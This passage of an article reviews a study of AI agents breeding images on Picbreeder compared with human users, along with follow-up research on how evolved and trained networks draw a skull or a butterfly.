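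Agents that remembered the whole session recovered some variety. However, they were also the only agents that Earle and colleagues instructed to explain how their picture differed from the rest of the archive and not to publish anything redundant or boring. The improvement may come from the instruction rather than the memory.

### A thousand personalities and a lot of noise

Giving the agents different personalities produced the best results. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,000 one-line traits, such as a preference for pictures that suggest campfire smoke or the habits of a plumber who searches for leaks. Each session drew one trait at random from a pool of 10, 100 or 1,000.

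With ten personalities, each agent kept to its own kind of picture. One was looking for the dry red of terracotta clay and published a long series of nearly identical red squares. With 1,000, the 100 pictures on offer are unlikely to include one that suits a given agent, so agents often have to start from one that doesn't. Earle and colleagues suggest that having to do this may also have helped push human users in new directions.

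Semantic Coverage reached 0.734 with 1,000 personalities, compared with 0.730 for people, a difference much smaller than the standard error of 0.013. Sakana AI's summary that diverse agents approached or matched the human archive on semantic diversity is a fair description of the score. But 10% to 20% of each 1,000-personality archive is dense, mostly grey patterns that show nothing a person can identify. Such patterns hardly appear in the other settings.

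These pictures can inflate a covering radius. An archive of 2,000 contains 200 to 400 of them, more than the 100 representatives, so they raise the radius if their captions all differ. There is good reason to expect that they do, because Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the captions and also chose the patterns, while playing an agent looking for something like a visual form of jealousy. If the model can find jealousy, leaking pipes or smoke in a texture, it is likely to give that texture a colourful description. Earle and colleagues compare the patterns to adversarial images, which fool a network into recognising something that isn't there, and propose captioning each one several times to see whether the descriptions agree. Recalculating the score without these patterns would be even simpler. Until somebody does, the tie with people is weak evidence of human-like variety.

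A faulty evaluator rewards the wrong things, as in the tool-design systems, but here no simulator can check whether a grey texture depicts jealousy.

A higher Tree Balance score doesn't mean a better result, since the random baseline scores highest and the 1,000 personalities score well above people. Earle and colleagues take the default agents' low score as a sign that they kept returning to the same few pictures, and the archives support this.

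### Two roads to a car

People and agents both bred a picture of a car, and the ancestors show the difference more clearly than the scores do. According to Earle and colleagues, the human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then the car. The agents' line began with an abstract bird. Its nine published pictures are titled "Chrome Bird", "Driver's Seat", "Dashboard View", "Vintage Chrome", "Chrome Insignia", "Vintage Hood Ornament", "Chrome Roadster", "Chrome Speedster" and "Chrome Streamliner".

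From the second picture on, everything is part of a car. Each session starts with a fresh copy of the model, and the sample of the archive shows no titles, so the later agents could not have read that they were looking at a dashboard. They must have seen something car-like in the picture themselves. The simplest explanation of the small steps is probably that copies of one model see the same thing in the same shiny curve, while different people see different things in it, such as an eye or a frog.

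The comparison covers only one hand-picked pair of lines, and it depends on labels. The model named its own pictures, whereas the researchers described the human ones afterwards. A frog that looks like a car may also have looked like a car to the person who branched it. Sakana AI concludes more broadly that people are better at noticing a lucky accident and following it up. The archives fit that view, but confirming it would require a record of the users' reasons, which Picbreeder never collected.

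### Newer models did worse

Gemini 3 Pro produced worse archives than its predecessor, the default Gemini 2.5 Pro, both visually and on Semantic Recall. It kept refining a few forms, especially mushrooms. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite drifted towards busy, abstract patterns, and two open Qwen3-VL models produced almost nothing else. Mixing the Gemini models in one run did not beat using Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

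In most of the tests described so far, a newer model from the same company did better, often by a lot. One possible reason for the exception is that companies train their models on tasks with a checkable result, and a model that has learned to finish tasks well may treat a mushroom as something to finish. Earle and colleagues similarly suggest that such training may make models less likely to act on a whim. They did not test this idea, and they compared the models mainly on one score, using a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro.

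The study has no results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or any other model from late 2026. These models might not fill an archive with can lids as earlier ones did, given how fast models improved on ARC-AGI-3. But that progress may not carry over to Picbreeder, because ARC-AGI-3 always has a way to win and Picbreeder doesn't. The cost of testing them may be an obstacle, since a run of about 10,000 pictures with full memory costs around $10,000, and Earle and colleagues spent about $150,000 in all.

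### Who the people were

Each agent setting has six repeats, but there is only one human archive, so the table gives the human scores a standard error of zero. Their uncertainty is probably larger than that of any agent's scores, because Picbreeder would certainly have produced a different archive if it had been restarted from scratch, and nobody knows how different.

The archive also comes from an unusual group of people. By 2010, the site had received over 85,000 visits, but only about 500 people had registered, and one of them had published more than 2,500 of the 7,500 pictures. The ten most productive users made more than half of the top-rated ones. Secretan and colleagues seeded the site and contributed 827 pictures, which may have made up a considerable share of the early archive. The human baseline is therefore roughly a few enthusiasts, some of them experts in the software, and many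 casual visitors.

Those people had more freedom than the agents. They could browse beyond the first page, read titles and tags, and stop whenever they liked. Their median session lasted 11 generations, but 29% of sessions went past 20 and the longest lasted 765. An agent that found a promising picture in its last generation had to publish it and stop. Another agent could branch the picture later, but only if it appeared in the sample and that agent found it as promising without having seen where it came from.

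No independent judges assessed the results. Earle and colleagues write that the human archive is instinctively more evocative and diverse, and the samples they print support this, but they knew which archive was which. A blind test would be easy to run. Strangers could look at unlabelled samples from both archives, say what each picture shows, and pick the more interesting sample. If they gave the grey patterns inconsistent names or none, that would also show how much of the Semantic Coverage score is real. Earle and colleagues recommend user studies of this kind.

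### Two skulls that look the same

The search produces both pictures and the networks that draw them, and some researchers think the networks matter more. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares the network that draws the Picbreeder skull with one trained by gradient descent to draw the same skull. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts all the connection strengths a little to reduce the error.

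They first rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered one that performs the same computation. They then replaced its connection strengths with random numbers and trained it to reproduce the skull, pixel by pixel. The training succeeded, and the two skulls look identical by eye. Gradient descent can therefore reach a fixed target, at least in a network of this shape. Training failed on the original, irregular wiring.

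Such a network takes only a position as input, so each node's output across all positions forms a picture that a researcher can look at. In the evolved network, these pictures become symmetric in the early layers, and separate nodes correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are a patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the final layer.

In the evolved network, changing the strength of one connection opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. Changing a single connection in the trained network makes the skull lose its shape. Kumar and colleagues chose examples that show each network at its best, and they published the full set.

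This matters in practice on a breeding site because breeding consists of small random changes. A user who breeds from the evolved skull gets other skulls and faces to choose from, while one who breeds from the trained skull mostly gets ruined images. Kumar and colleagues also suspect that large AI models have the same internal disorder, which could limit their creativity. Their evidence for this is thin. They cite, for example, GPT-3 adding up pencils correctly but farm animals incorrectly. A network that draws one picture is also very different from a language model.

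Earle and colleagues repeated the test on a skull that their agents had bred. Changing one connection altered it smoothly, and the result mostly still looked like a skull, but no connection controlled the mouth or an eye. The agents' skull therefore falls somewhere between the other two. However, it is a single, cruder skull, and its smoothness may be due to the evolutionary software, which builds up the network's wiring as it runs, rather than the agents' choices.

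In a June 2026 follow-up, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues kept the wiring of an evolved network, replaced its connection strengths with random ones and trained it by gradient descent. Some of the order came back, including a tendency towards left-right symmetry. They also started from a dense trained network and repeatedly removed nodes that duplicated others, which cut it from 5,477 connections to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric node pictures. Three standard methods of thinning out a network did not have this effect. The best number of layers was different for each picture. So part of the apparent benefit of a search without a goal comes from the wiring, which a researcher can supply by other means.

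The second follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, November 2026), comes from the group that first made the claim, including Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who worked on the skull comparison. The researchers train a network to draw a Picbreeder butterfly while a second, small network is trained to compress the first one's node pictures. The first network is rewarded for matching the butterfly and for being easy to compress, which discourages patchwork because patchwork is hard to compress. To keep the second network from learning to compress the patchwork, the researchers update it only on the parts it already reconstructs best.

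Sheppard and colleagues judged by eye that the resulting node pictures are more regular than those from ordinary training. They also tried the method on division in a number system that wraps around at 97. A network trained on some of these division problems usually memorises them first and learns the general rule much later. With the best version of the method, the network learned the rule in about a twelfth of the training steps.

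Kumar and colleagues had speculated that only a wandering path like Picbreeder's leads to such orderly networks. Sheppard and colleagues now conclude that gradient descent with a fixed target may also produce them, given the right extra pressure. Putting their butterfly back into Picbreeder would show whether people or agents can breed something new from it, which is the test of order that matters.
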